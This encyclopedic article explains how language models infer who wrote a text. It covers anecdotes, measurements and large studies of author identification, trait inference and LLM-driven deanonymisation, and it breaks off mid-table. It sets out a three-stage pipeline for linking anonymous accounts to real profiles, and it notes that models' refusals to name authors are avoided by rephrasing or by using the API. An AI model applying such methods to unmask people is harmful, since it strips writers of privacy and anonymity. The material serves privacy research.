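# Truesight: how language models infer who wrote a text

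## What truesight means and why predicting text produces it

Truesight is a language model's ability to infer facts about a text's origin that the text does not state. Given an unsigned paragraph, a model may name its author, guess that the author works in finance and learned English as a second language, or guess that the paragraph is part of a test. The name comes from the cyborgism community, a loose group of people, including the pseudonymous researcher janus (@repligate), who write and do research in close partnership with language models. The community's wiki defines truesight as the ability to "infer a surprising amount about the data-generation process that produced its prompt", and gives a user's identity, motivations and context as examples. A prompt is the text a model is given to respond to. The data-generation process includes the writer, the writer's purpose, the time of writing,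 the website the writer had in mind, and any program that helped produce the text.

It is uncertain when the word was first used. *Language Models Model Us*, a May 2024 post about guessing writers' traits, credits it to janus and says it first appeared on Twitter, as far as the post's author knew. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist on statistics and AI, keeps a bibliography of the subject, the *'truesight (stylometry)' directory* (2023), whose page dates from 11 October 2023. (Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style.) When janus posted notes on GPT-4 late that year, the post put the word in quotation marks and explained it, so most readers presumably did not know it yet. The directory also lists two much older pieces of fiction, by Philip K. Dick (1967) and Anders Sandberg (2010), probably for their theme and not for the word.

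Observers had noticed the ability in weaker models too. jd_pressman, who had watched janus demonstrate GPT-3, recalled a prompt to name the famous authors an unknown author most resembled. The task required no knowledge of the unknown author, only of someone similar enough to compare. This demonstration convinced jd_pressman more than any other that GPT-3 modelled the source of its text.

The word therefore covers three kinds of inference: who wrote a text, what the writer is like, and in what circumstances the text was written. A model can normally name the writer only if that person's work was in its training data. It can guess the age, sex or native language of an unfamiliar writer because people of the same age or background tend to write in similar ways. Circumstances range from trivial details, such as the use of a phone keyboard, to the model's own situation, which janus meant in remarking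 that a model can truesight itself. Gwern's 2025 *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* lists age, nationality, sex and the identity of well-published authors as things a model can infer, sometimes from a single paragraph. *Truesight*, an essay proposing a benchmark, recommends scoring traits and identity separately, and criticizes the evidence so far as mostly striking stories.

### Base models and the first anecdotes

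The stories began with base models, which *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a guide to working with them, defines as language models before any fine-tuning. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe a language model's primary training as predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. A base model has had no other training. Given half a blog post, it writes the other half, and may go on to add a byline, a date and readers' comments. A chat model is a base model that a company has trained further to answer as an assistant, usually by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in 2023 as a chat model and gave only selected researchers access to the base version.

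In early 2024 the alignment researcher Jozdien reported two incidents with that base version. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, tried to use it as a writing assistant by simulating a conversation about a text in progress, and the simulated assistant kept identifying him as Eric Drexler. In the other incident, a fairly well-known Haskell programmer, whom Jozdien called "Alice", gave the model two draft paragraphs of a blog post. After about two rounds of continuation, it produced a link to her repository of drafts, with her name in it.

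Both stories are second-hand. In a reply to Beth Barnes, the founder of the AI evaluation organisation METR, janus wrote that the records of the two incidents might not be recoverable. Without them, nobody can check what the prompts contained or how many continuations were generated before the ones that were retold.

Jozdien told the stories to make a point about testing. Evaluators at the time mostly gave a chat model a defined task and scored the result. But a model more readily makes inferences about the user when it is free to continue a text as the user, or to write things that at first look like hallucinations. An evaluator could run many tests and never see this ability, so Jozdien argued for more open-ended evaluations. Anecdotes can show little more than that such inferences are possible, but that is enough to support this argument.

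A commenter under *Language Models Model Us* gave a fuller account, with mixed results. The commenter spent hours on a personal text, formatted it as a blog post and requested several continuations from GPT-4 base. One was a second post, titled "ideas i endorse". It included beliefs that the commenter held, thought statistically rare, and did not think the text had revealed. It also included beliefs the commenter did not hold, and it missed the commenter's main preoccupation, AI and the long-term future. A reader who picks one continuation out of several and then judges its accuracy can easily overrate it, as a fortune-teller's client might, so a case like this is weak evidence for any particular level of skill.

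### Why a predictor gains by guessing the author

Authors differ in what they write next, so a model that can tell them apart predicts better. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model predicting the next word can infer and represent properties of the agent likely to have produced the text so far, even though training never shows it that agent's beliefs or goals directly. *Truesight* goes further and calls the writer's identity the strongest predictor of the next token. It offers no measurement to support this, and the text's topic and language must be serious candidates too. The argument needs only the weaker claim that knowing the author helps prediction.

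In symbols, with *a* standing for a possible author:

p(next token | text) = Σₐ p(next token | text, a) × p(a | text)

The right-hand side is an average of what each possible author would write next, weighted by the probability that this author wrote the text so far. Suppose that either Ann or Ben wrote a text, and that Ann would use a certain word next nine times in ten, Ben one time in ten. A predictor that considers the two equally likely gives the word a probability of 0.5, while one that assigns Ann a 99% probability gives it 0.892. Training penalises a model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the word does come next, the penalty is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the first predictor and 0.11 for the second. Over a very large number of tokens, training therefore favours any use of the earlier text that separates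 Ann from Ben, even if nobody sets authorship as a task.

The weights follow from Bayes' rule:

p(a | text) ∝ p(text | a) × p(a)

Here p(a), the prior, is the probability that author a wrote the text, judged before reading it. It is far higher for a prolific blogger than for someone who has posted twice. The other factor measures how well the text fits the author. Because the evidence from independent cues multiplies, many weak cues can outweigh a very small prior. In an invented example, a text has twenty independent cues, such as a spelling, a favourite connective or a habit with commas, and each is twice as likely if one particular author wrote the text as if somebody else did. Together they favour that author by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. If the prior was one in a million, the odds that this author wrote the text are now roughly even. Five more such cues would raise the probability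 to 97%.

Real cues are correlated. A writer who spells "colour" with a *u* is also more likely to write "whilst" and to put the day before the month, so a reader who counts these as three independent cues will be too confident. If the twenty cues came in five bundles of four that always occurred together, they would multiply the odds for the author by only 2⁵, or 32, and the author's probability would be about 1 in 31,000.

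No one knows whether a large model actually carries out the computation in the formula. Ku and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, along with its ideal solution, and the procedure the system uses to approximate that solution. They treat Bayesian inference as part of the ideal and recommend it as a benchmark even for systems that only roughly approximate it. When researchers asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of logically related events, its answers departed from this ideal by systematically breaking the rules of probability. Some support for a closer match comes from sources of text much simpler than a human writer. *Language Models Model Us* cites work by Adam Shai and collaborators, who found that transformers, the type of network behind language models, learn to track the processes generating their input when those processes are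 small finite-state machines.

The prior does affect behaviour. Ku and colleagues recount a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. A guess about an author should also lean towards the common case when the text contains little evidence.

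According to janus's notes on GPT-4 base, the model tended to infer janus's traits very well when given more than a couple of paragraphs of careful writing. Given less, it assumed a more typical author, someone demographically more usual for the work, with more formal education and more conventional reasons for an interest in GPT, but also more fanatical and more naive about existential risk. These errors mostly went away with enough good text. The model also assumed that janus wrote everything for the forum LessWrong, and it usually dated the writing to 2020 or 2021. The notes don't say whether more text corrected these two biases. They also give no counts, and janus was both the subject of the guesses and the judge of their accuracy.

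### A measurement on two comments

janus also gave numbers in the reply to Barnes. The test used two comments from the discussion of Jozdien's report, one by Gwern and one by Barnes. Each prompt was the text of a comment followed by the words "comment by", and janus recorded the log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. This method avoids the fortune-teller problem because it measures the probability the model gave to the right name and doesn't depend on a lucky continuation.

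Given Gwern's comment of about 300 words, GPT-4 base assigned about 92% probability to his name: 84.6% to the token "gw", which almost always continues as "gwern", and 7.5% to "G", which leads to "Gwern". Given Barnes's comment, it assigned about 6% to "Beth", less than it gave "adam", "ev" or "Daniel". janus ran the same prompts through davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training cutoff.

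| Model | Token | Probability on Gwern's comment | Probability on Barnes's comment | Gain on the right comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base | "gw" | 84.6% | 2.4% | 3.57 nats (35 times) |
| GPT-4 base | "Beth" | 0.005% | 5.9% | 7.00 nats (1,098 times) |
| davinci-002 | "gw" | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.43 nats (4 times) |
| davinci-002 | "Beth" | 0.003% | 0.01% | 1.38 nats (4 times) |

The last column is the most informative. Barnes was not the model's first guess for her own comment, but that comment made her name about 1,098 times likelier than Gwern's comment did. Gwern's gain looks smaller because the model gave him 2.4% even on somebody else's comment, and a probability of 2.4% can rise at most 42-fold. That 2.4% reflects how strongly the model expected Gwern in this kind of discussion. davinci-002 also gave each person a higher probability on their own comment, but its best guess for Gwern's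 comment was a name beginning with "j".

janus expected that text as revealing as Barnes's comment would lead a model to name the writer after a dozen or so attempts. With a 5.9% chance per attempt, twelve independent attempts give about an even chance of producing the name at least once. People who work with base models often generate many continuations and keep the interesting ones, so a writer's name will turn up in their sessions and anecdotes much more often than its probability in a single attempt suggests.

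Two comments are a tiny sample, and both are easier to attribute than most text. They are about testing language models and were posted on a forum where only a limited circle discusses that subject, so the topic alone rules out most people. Gwern is among the most prolific writers in that circle, and *Language Models Model Us* warns that most people have far less text in the training data than he does. The token "Beth" could also be the start of a different Beth's name. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the results, though, because the comments were written after GPT-4's release. The same thread gives one rough figure for harder material, about 10% accuracy at identifying who wrote a tweet.

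### Whether assistant training hides the ability

Jozdien's case for open-ended testing rests partly on the belief that chat models show less truesight than their base models. Assistant training might damage the ability or only discourage models from using it in their answers. *Truesight* favours the second explanation. Training may have taught models that announcing a person's demographics is rude, in which case a refusal to speculate gives the tester no information. The essay suggests making the model choose from fixed options, or comparing the log-probabilities it assigns to them. In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, Gwern argues more generally that any result from prompting is a loose lower bound on truesight, because a model can fail to express information that its internal state contains.

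Gwern's experience nevertheless counts against the idea that assistant training hides much. In the comments where jd_pressman had described the GPT-3 demonstration, Gwern replied that he had never had difficulty reproducing his identification in the public ChatGPT. It also recognised the blogger Scott Alexander. It sometimes refused to identify a person, but he usually found this easy to overcome. He doubted that the model's stated reasoning was its real reasoning. When it attributed a recent Reddit comment to Alexander, it gave a username that does not exist, which also suggests that it had not looked the comment up.

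A later informal test points the other way. The blogger dynomight gave an unpublished post to ten chat models of late 2025 and asked who had written it. Claude 4.5 Opus and Kimi K2 answered correctly. The other eight were wrong, and five of them named Scott Alexander, as you would expect if a model falls back on a famous name. When dynomight repeated the test with the hint that the author was not Scott Alexander, Claude was right again, Kimi answered only "A", and several of the others still named Alexander. The older base model Llama 3.1 405B, given the post followed by "Author:", wrote "dynomiiiiiiiiiight". The extra letters probably come from a subscription form on the blog that once spelled the name that way.

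This comparison is only suggestive, because Llama 3.1 405B differs from the ten chat models in training data and size as well as in its lack of assistant training, and the prompts also differed. A fair test would compare a base model with the chat model built from it, on the same texts. Gwern's and dynomight's results are compatible if assistant training weakens or masks the signal. Chat models would then still identify a writer as conspicuous as Gwern, but would often mistake a less prominent writer for a more famous one.

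In 2024 janus wrote that truesight was "improving drastically with model scale" and that noisy abilities in one generation of models often became robust in the next. janus believed GPT-5 would identify Barnes. The published evidence was a comparison of two models, in which GPT-4 base gave the right name a higher probability than davinci-002 did, by a factor of about 66 for Gwern and 576 for Barnes. The forecast of rapid improvement has held up well, though *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy still depends on how much of a person's writing a model is likely to have seen.

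## Naming the author of a single text

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has published a great deal online, gives unpublished drafts to every new model and asks who wrote them. The models had generally given "flattering wrong answers", according to a post of hers quoted in SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026). In April 2026 she tried Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, and it named her from 125 words of an unpublished political column about a Ukrainian television series. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander.

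### Piper's test and its replications

Piper is known for political columns, so in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026) she also tested texts less like her published work. She reports that Opus 4.7 named her from a school progress report, a film review (a genre she has never published in) and a college application essay she wrote 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to identify her. ChatGPT also named her from the review and the essay. The essay is the weakest of these cases because it describes competitive debating, which Piper concedes may have given her away.

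To rule out a leak from her account, Piper ran the test in incognito mode with memory switched off. She then got the same answer on a friend's computer and through the API, the interface by which programs call a model. The precaution was needed, because when one of her readers repeated the test, the model first named writers listed in the reader's own settings. After the reader deleted the list, it repeatedly named Piper.

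Other writers had similar results. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who cut her unpublished texts shorter and shorter to see how little Claude needed to identify her. Claude needed 1,441 words of one text, 1,132 of a science fiction novel, and as few as 124 of a eulogy for her mother, from which she had removed the most specific biographical details. The blogger Jeff Kaufman tested Opus 4.7, ChatGPT and Gemini on three recent texts, an email to a board and two separate paragraphs from an unpublished post. All three models named him each time, but none recognised him from any of four college application drafts from 2003, which ran from 332 to 602 words. Kaufman's style may have changed more than Piper's since then, or the debating may have given Piper's essay away.

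Stevens, a much less known writer, reported the most surprising success in *Claude knows who you are*. Stevens gave Opus 4.7 two paragraphs about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move, a subject almost absent from Stevens's public writing, and the model reliably named Stevens as the author. The prompt also contained a long introduction in Stevens's own words, which said that Claude had identified the same writer before, but the introduction alone did not produce the name. However, the same prompt worked at least 90% of the time on one day and about 15% of the time on the next.

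People with little public writing mostly stayed anonymous. Piper gave Opus 4.7 passages by friends who publish little under their own names, and it could not name the friends. Mills had blogged under a real name for more than ten years, but reports in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that a model could not identify Mills from the full text of a published post, even though the pasted text included the blog's title.

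Tests on writing by Piper's friends also raise a doubt about her own case. Given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, Opus 4.7 guessed Piper and another member of the channel. It mistook a second friend for yet another friend. Piper concludes that people pick up habits of style from their circle. Mills argues instead that Piper is the best-known representative of a certain style, so a model that recognises only the style will name her and be right whenever she is the author. One of her readers suggested that Opus 4.7 might even have learned that Piper is someone who asks models to guess authors. In Bayesian terms, her prior is high, and her text may add little evidence.

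Anecdotes can't show how often models name the right author, partly because writers are more likely to post about it when a model identifies them than when it doesn't. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists several more successes with Opus 4.7, but nobody knows how many failed attempts went unreported. Measuring a hit rate requires testing many writers, chosen without regard to the outcome. A commenter under *Claude doesn't know who you are* found that one later model did worse than Opus 4.7 on a small set of samples.

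### A test on 18,677 texts

In a November 2026 study, Desai and colleagues gave each model a single text and asked for the author's name, supporting observations and a level of confidence. The models had no web access, tools, list of candidates or writing samples.

The researchers chose texts that a model could not have memorised together with the author's name. Two of the six collections were private. The first was 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a major machine learning conference. Hal Daumé, who co-chaired the conference's programme and co-wrote the study, ran this part alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. The second was 398 reviews by six people, four of whom also co-wrote the study. The other four collections were journal reviews, research papers on language processing, short stories and Reddit comments. These were public, but all were posted after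 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 came out in November, but its knowledge cutoff is in June, before any of these texts were posted. The researchers removed bylines, reviewers' names and any comment that contained its author's username.

The table gives the percentage of answered texts for which each model named the right person. For papers, any one of the co-authors counted.

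| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Other private reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
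| Journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

The ICML figures count a name as correct even if the first name is abbreviated or the middle name is missing. With exact matching, Fable 5.2 drops to 50.1%. Its lead is probably a little exaggerated, since it ran at high reasoning effort (the amount of thinking a model does before it answers) while Opus 5.5, Argon and Sol ran at medium. The journal reviews look hard mainly because Pangram, a trained detector of AI text, labelled about half of them as AI-written. Fable 5.2 reached 39% on the others and 78% on reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. The Reddit comments all had at least 200 words and came from 32 mostly technical or academic forums, so 31% is not a reliable estimate for one-line replies elsewhere.

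Fable 5.2 named 26% of 860 Reddit users at least once, or about 225 different people. Guessing one default name for each of the 32 forums could have identified at most 32 of them, so the simple form of the default-guess objection does not explain the result. A model might still have a default name for each narrow subject, in which case the objection would be about topic.

Fable 5.2's answers were also more consistent than Stevens's. Over five runs on the Reddit comments, its accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. It was right every time on 25% of the comments and wrong every time on 63%.

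Its stated confidence was informative but too low, averaging 17% on the public texts when its accuracy was 27%. It gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right, which accounts for about four fifths of all its correct identifications. Only 0.3% of all answers gave a wrong name with a confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek's confidence was uninformative, averaging 43% when its accuracy was 5%.

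The 87% figure depends on how many of the texts come from writers the model can recognise. About 3 in 100 texts received a wrong name with at least 25% confidence. If that rate held in a collection where only 1 in 100 texts came from someone the model could recognise, wrong names would outnumber right ones by about three to one.

### What makes a writer recognisable

Accuracy rises steeply with the amount a person has published. Fable 5.2 named the author of 2% of comments by Reddit users with no posts or comments in the same forum over an earlier twelve-month period, 13% by users with 1 to 50, and 69% by users with more than 500. Accuracy also differed between forums, at 79% in one for the programming language C++ and 13% in one for anthropology, possibly because labs train more heavily on pages about programming. In fiction, Fable 5.2 named the author of 4% of stories by writers with no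 profile on the book site Goodreads, and of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 reader ratings there.

The model's familiarity rating is a still better predictor. The researchers showed the model only the name or username, asked for a rating from 0 to 3, and averaged two answers. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it rated 0 and 76% of those it rated 3. Opus 5.5's rating ranks a Reddit account it identified above one it did not 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the count of recent posts. For ICML reviewers, the number of papers and the number of citations hardly predicted whether the model would name them. Argon's ratings also predict Opus 5.5's accuracy, so the ratings appear to track something about the writers' presence in training data generally rather than a quirk of one model.

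A model can know of a person without knowing how that person writes, and so fail to identify their text. In a further experiment on 565 Reddit accounts, Opus 5.5 rated 385 as familiar but identified only 166 of these from real comments. The researchers had it write two comments in the style of each account, given the username and forum, and asked it who had written them. It named the intended person from at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 accounts it had identified, but for only 4% of the other familiar accounts. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so they might not fool a human reader.

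More reasoning helps chiefly with writers the model knows slightly. The researchers tested this on 442 Reddit comments from 216 accounts. For Fable 5.2 the percentages were:

| Familiarity with the account | Low effort | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| A little familiar | 8.0 | 6.7 | 18.0 | 38.2 |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7 | 71.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
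| Very familiar | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

The second row is based on only 19 accounts, but Opus 5.5 shows the same pattern, rising from 11.2% to 33.6%. The main results used high effort for Fable 5.2, so they probably understate how well it can identify slightly known writers.

Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, although established writers may also publish longer stories, which could explain some of the difference. In the smaller set of private reviews, it named the reviewer for 68% of ordinary reviews and 31% of meta-reviews, which are much shorter summaries written by a senior reviewer.

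### Topic or style

Reviewers often recommend their own papers, which is one clue that has nothing to do with style. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of the journal reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and in 17% of the rest. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews had such a citation, so self-citation can't explain most of the successes on these reviews. The 17% is low partly because some of the reviews were written by AI. Excluding those roughly doubles Argon's accuracy on reviews without a self-citation, from 12.5% to 24.6%. No one has made the same check on the ICML reviews, because the study's ethics approval did not cover it.

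A model might also name an author by knowing who works on a subject. To measure this, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that Pangram labelled human-written and asked Opus 5.5 for two researchers who work on each paper's problem. The model named a co-author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model named a co-author for 76%.

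So a detailed enough description of a paper's topic is often enough to identify its author. The rise from 53% to 76% amounts to about eight papers, and it doesn't isolate the effect of style, because a full paper contains more content than its abstract, including citations, and the question had also changed. The contrast is clearer for journal reviews. The reviewed paper's title and abstract led to the right reviewer in 2% of cases, and the review itself did in 28%. The review helps identify which of many possible reviewers wrote it, but this may be due to opinions and expertise as much as wording.

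Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a signed review for *Nature Sustainability* to Caspar Kaiser, with 27% confidence. The model explained that the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher and a specialist view about income and happiness left a few candidates. British spelling with slightly non-native syntax then excluded most of them, by the same account. If the explanation is accurate, this case shows how a model could combine many weak cues from content and style.

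### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Piper doubted that the models' explanations describe how they identified her. Claude justified attributing the film review to her by saying that effective altruists, whose movement she is associated with, famously love the film. She thinks this is untrue. ChatGPT said that her college essay clearly came from someone who would go on to explain complex policy. She believes the models detect small habits in her prose and then make up reasoning to explain their guesses.

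Desai and colleagues found far fewer falsehoods. They extracted claims about the outside world from the explanations that Opus 5.5, Argon, Sol and DeepSeek gave for ICML reviews, and had Argon check them with Google Search. Argon found support for 95.9% of the 5,414 claims it could assess. It was checking some of its own claims, and Fable 5.2 came out too late to be included. The explanations averaged fewer than one claim about the outside world each. Most observations were about the review itself or were speculation about the reviewer, and a search can't verify speculation.

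Even a perfect score would not rule out Piper's main suspicion, because a reason can be true without having produced the answer. Fable 5.2 correctly named Joyce Carol Oates as the author of a new story in *The New Yorker*, and cited clipped sentences without subjects and sentences that begin with "For". If Oates does write like this, the model may still have recognised her by some rhythm that it cannot describe, and then listed features that anyone who knows her work could list.

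Some evidence suggests that models' explanations are less consistent about which factors were decisive than about which evidence they cite. When the researchers compared repeated explanations of the same text by Opus 5.5, the evidence cited had an overlap of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the factors it called decisive had an overlap of 0.73. Explanations for correct answers tended to mention technical reasoning or earlier work, while those for wrong answers tended to mention the layout of a review. That could mean that content reveals who the writer is, or only that a model that can't identify the writer has little besides layout to cite. A direct test would be to alter one cited feature at a time and check whether the model names a different writer.

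### What hinders identification

Rewriting is a cruder version of that test, since it changes the wording and is meant to keep the content. The researchers had Argon rewrite each text twice to make the author's style harder to recognise, then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the original author. On the private reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%, so much of what identified these reviewers was probably in the wording. On Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. Accuracy changed least on papers and stories, whose research problems and plots survive a change of phrasing. Opus 5.5 still named an author for 31.4% of the papers, down from 34.7%, though Argon fell further, from 31.7% to 25%. On stories, Argon fell from 18.6% to 15.8%. Rewriting gave well-known writers little protection. Of 34 stories whose authors Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, it identified the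 writer of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 after. The researchers did not test Fable 5.2 on the rewritten texts.

The user is harder to identify when an AI wrote the text outright. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of the journal reviews that Pangram labelled as AI-written and 45% of those it labelled as human-written. Reviewers who have a model write their reviews may also be less prominent, which would explain part of the gap.

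Refusals offer little protection at present. Through the API, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused on fewer than 2% of texts, and the other models refused even less often. Refusals were much more common in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where Fable 5.2 gave no answer on 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API. The wording of the request also matters. In a separate sample of 500 comments, a plain request for the username in Claude Code produced a name only 34 times, while the study's longer prompt produced one 291 times. Fable 5.2's most common reason for refusing was the harm of naming the wrong person. Developers could evidently make refusals more common, but anyone who can rephrase a question or use the API can avoid most of the current ones.

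Deleting old posts does not help against existing models. What a model has learned about a writer is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, which the writer cannot change. Deletion can only affect models trained later, and only if their developers have not kept a copy of the posts.

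## Inferring traits, linking accounts and the limits of anonymity

A model can infer a lot about a writer it cannot name. To guess that a writer is a nurse or lives in Melbourne, it needs only the writing of other nurses or other people in Melbourne, and its training data contains plenty of both. Guessing a trait also takes less evidence than guessing a name, because the prior probability is much higher. Four independent cues, each twice as likely from a woman as from a man, raise the probability that a writer is female from 50% to 94%.

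*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives an example of a short text that states neither the writer's home nor age. The writer complains about traffic near "the Industrial Area roundabout", found the mall crowded before Maghrib (the sunset prayer), paid 28 for snacks and karak (a spiced milk tea), and remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the opening of the Asian Games. Industrial Area is a well-known district of Doha, Qatar, and the other local details fit the Gulf. The model estimates an age of 28 to 33, which fits someone who was between 12 and 17 in 2010. Neither inference is certain. Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates, has industrial areas too, and a pupil who was seven in 2010 would now be 23. The model has to rely on what is typical, which also led GPT-4 base to mistake janus for a more conventional writer when it had little text.

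### Measurements on Reddit profiles and essays

In October 2023, Staab, Vero and colleagues published *Beyond Memorization*, the first comprehensive study of language models' ability to infer personal traits from text. They collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and spent about 112 hours labelling them for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. The labellers could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for the hardest cases, while the nine models tested received only the comments.

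GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). It was 86.2% accurate on location, which it had to name without a list of options. Accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest. The researchers estimated that a model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and worked 240 times as fast.

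GPT-4's 85.5% measures how often it agreed with human labellers on traits they had been able to infer, not the share of these people's traits that it could work out. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible labels, and the test used only the 1,066 of which the labellers were at least "quite certain". About a quarter of all the labels were in the easiest of five grades of difficulty, where the text often states the trait directly.

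*Language Models Model Us* tested a weaker model, GPT-3.5, on essays from 2012 profiles on the dating site OKCupid, using about 300 words per person. The users had supplied their own details, so the correct answers did not depend on a labeller's guess. GPT-3.5 was right about the writer's sex 86% of the time. In a large OKCupid dataset about 61% of users were men, so answering "male" every time would probably have scored around 60%. To check whether GPT-3.5 had memorised the profiles, the post repeated the test on student essays too recent to be in its training data, and accuracy was still 80%.

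The main measure was the Brier score, which compares the model's probabilities with the correct answer and here ranges from 0 (certain and right) to 2 (certain and wrong). The baseline gave every writer the proportions found in the whole population. GPT-3.5 clearly beat it on sex, education and ethnicity, but not on age or sexual orientation. Gwern objected that the age result might be due to the data. Users of a dating site cluster in a narrow range of ages, and the test divided them at 30, an age they have a reason to lie about. GPT-4 showed no significant improvement in a brief comparison, possibly because training against bias had made it less likely to guess.

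More recent results are hard to compare with these. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite AutoProfiler, a 2025 system of four cooperating agents that extracted personal attributes with 85–92% accuracy. GPT-4's result in 2023 was close to that, but on different data. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) gave four models 50 tweets per user and asked for the user's occupation and interests. Gemini did best. GPT-4o and DeepSeek did about equally well on broad categories of occupation and worse on narrow ones.

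Part of the difficulty is that Staab and colleagues kept their Reddit profiles private to protect the people in them. *SPARC* (2026) describes the main alternatives. RedDust covers more than 300,000 Reddit users but takes its labels from what users disclosed about themselves, and SynthPAI consists of over 7,800 comments that language models wrote in the role of invented people. Results also depend on the rules of the test. *GraphProfiler* (2026) lets a model answer "unknown" when the texts support no inference, whereas Staab and colleagues asked for three guesses at every attribute. GPT-4o is also far behind the models of late 2026. Those models are much better at naming authors, so they are probably better at inferring traits too, but the studies above do not measure by how much.

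### The user model inside the network

A model may infer traits of its user without being asked to. Researchers can look for these inferences in the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a trait from those numbers. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on a chat version of Llama 2 to predict the user's age, sex, education and socioeconomic status. They displayed the results beside the conversation as it went on, and users could correct the model's inferences by changing the activations.

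A network may contain information that has no effect on its answers, so a successful probe shows only that the information is present. To test for an effect, researchers must change the information and see whether the answers change. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, where models decided which job applicants to interview. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or sex, in favour of Black and female applicants. Subtle cues such as a college affiliation could be enough to bias the models, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias. The researchers then found the directions in the activations that corresponded to race and sex and neutralised them.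 The gap fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%, which is good evidence that the inferred traits had been influencing the decisions.

A probe finds only the traits its designer thought to look for. In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, Gwern proposes instead using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something people can recognise. If some of them represent facts about the author, researchers could measure what a model has inferred even when its output doesn't reveal it. This is only a proposal, and it would still need a way to distinguish a feature for "the author is a doctor" from one for "the text is about medicine".

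### From traits to an identity

A few traits can be enough to identify a person. Lermen and colleagues cite the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's earlier finding that postcode, birth date and sex together identify 87% of Americans. Language models can work from ordinary posts, whereas traditional deanonymisation methods needed structured data. One well-known attack, for example, matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

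Lermen and colleagues divide the process into three main stages. A model first summarizes the identifying details in an account's posts, such as jobs, places, interests and writing habits. A search then compares this summary with summaries of many other profiles and returns the most similar ones. Finally, a model checks the most likely candidates for details that agree with or contradict the account's, and names a match or declines to. This method needs another profile of the same person to compare with, but unlike the models that named Piper, it does not need to have learned the person's style in training, so it can identify people who are not well known as writers.

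The researchers tested the method on 987 people who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles and their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts and tried to reconnect the accounts and profiles. With 1,000 candidate accounts, the method reached 68.3% recall at 90% precision, meaning that it correctly matched 68.3% of the people who had a match in the pool, and 90% of the matches it gave were right. For every 1,000 such people, it would correctly match 683, give a wrong account for about 76 and decline to answer for 241.

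Recall fell to about 55% when the pool grew to roughly 89,000 accounts. The table shows recall (in per cent) in that larger pool as the required precision rises.

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without a language model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
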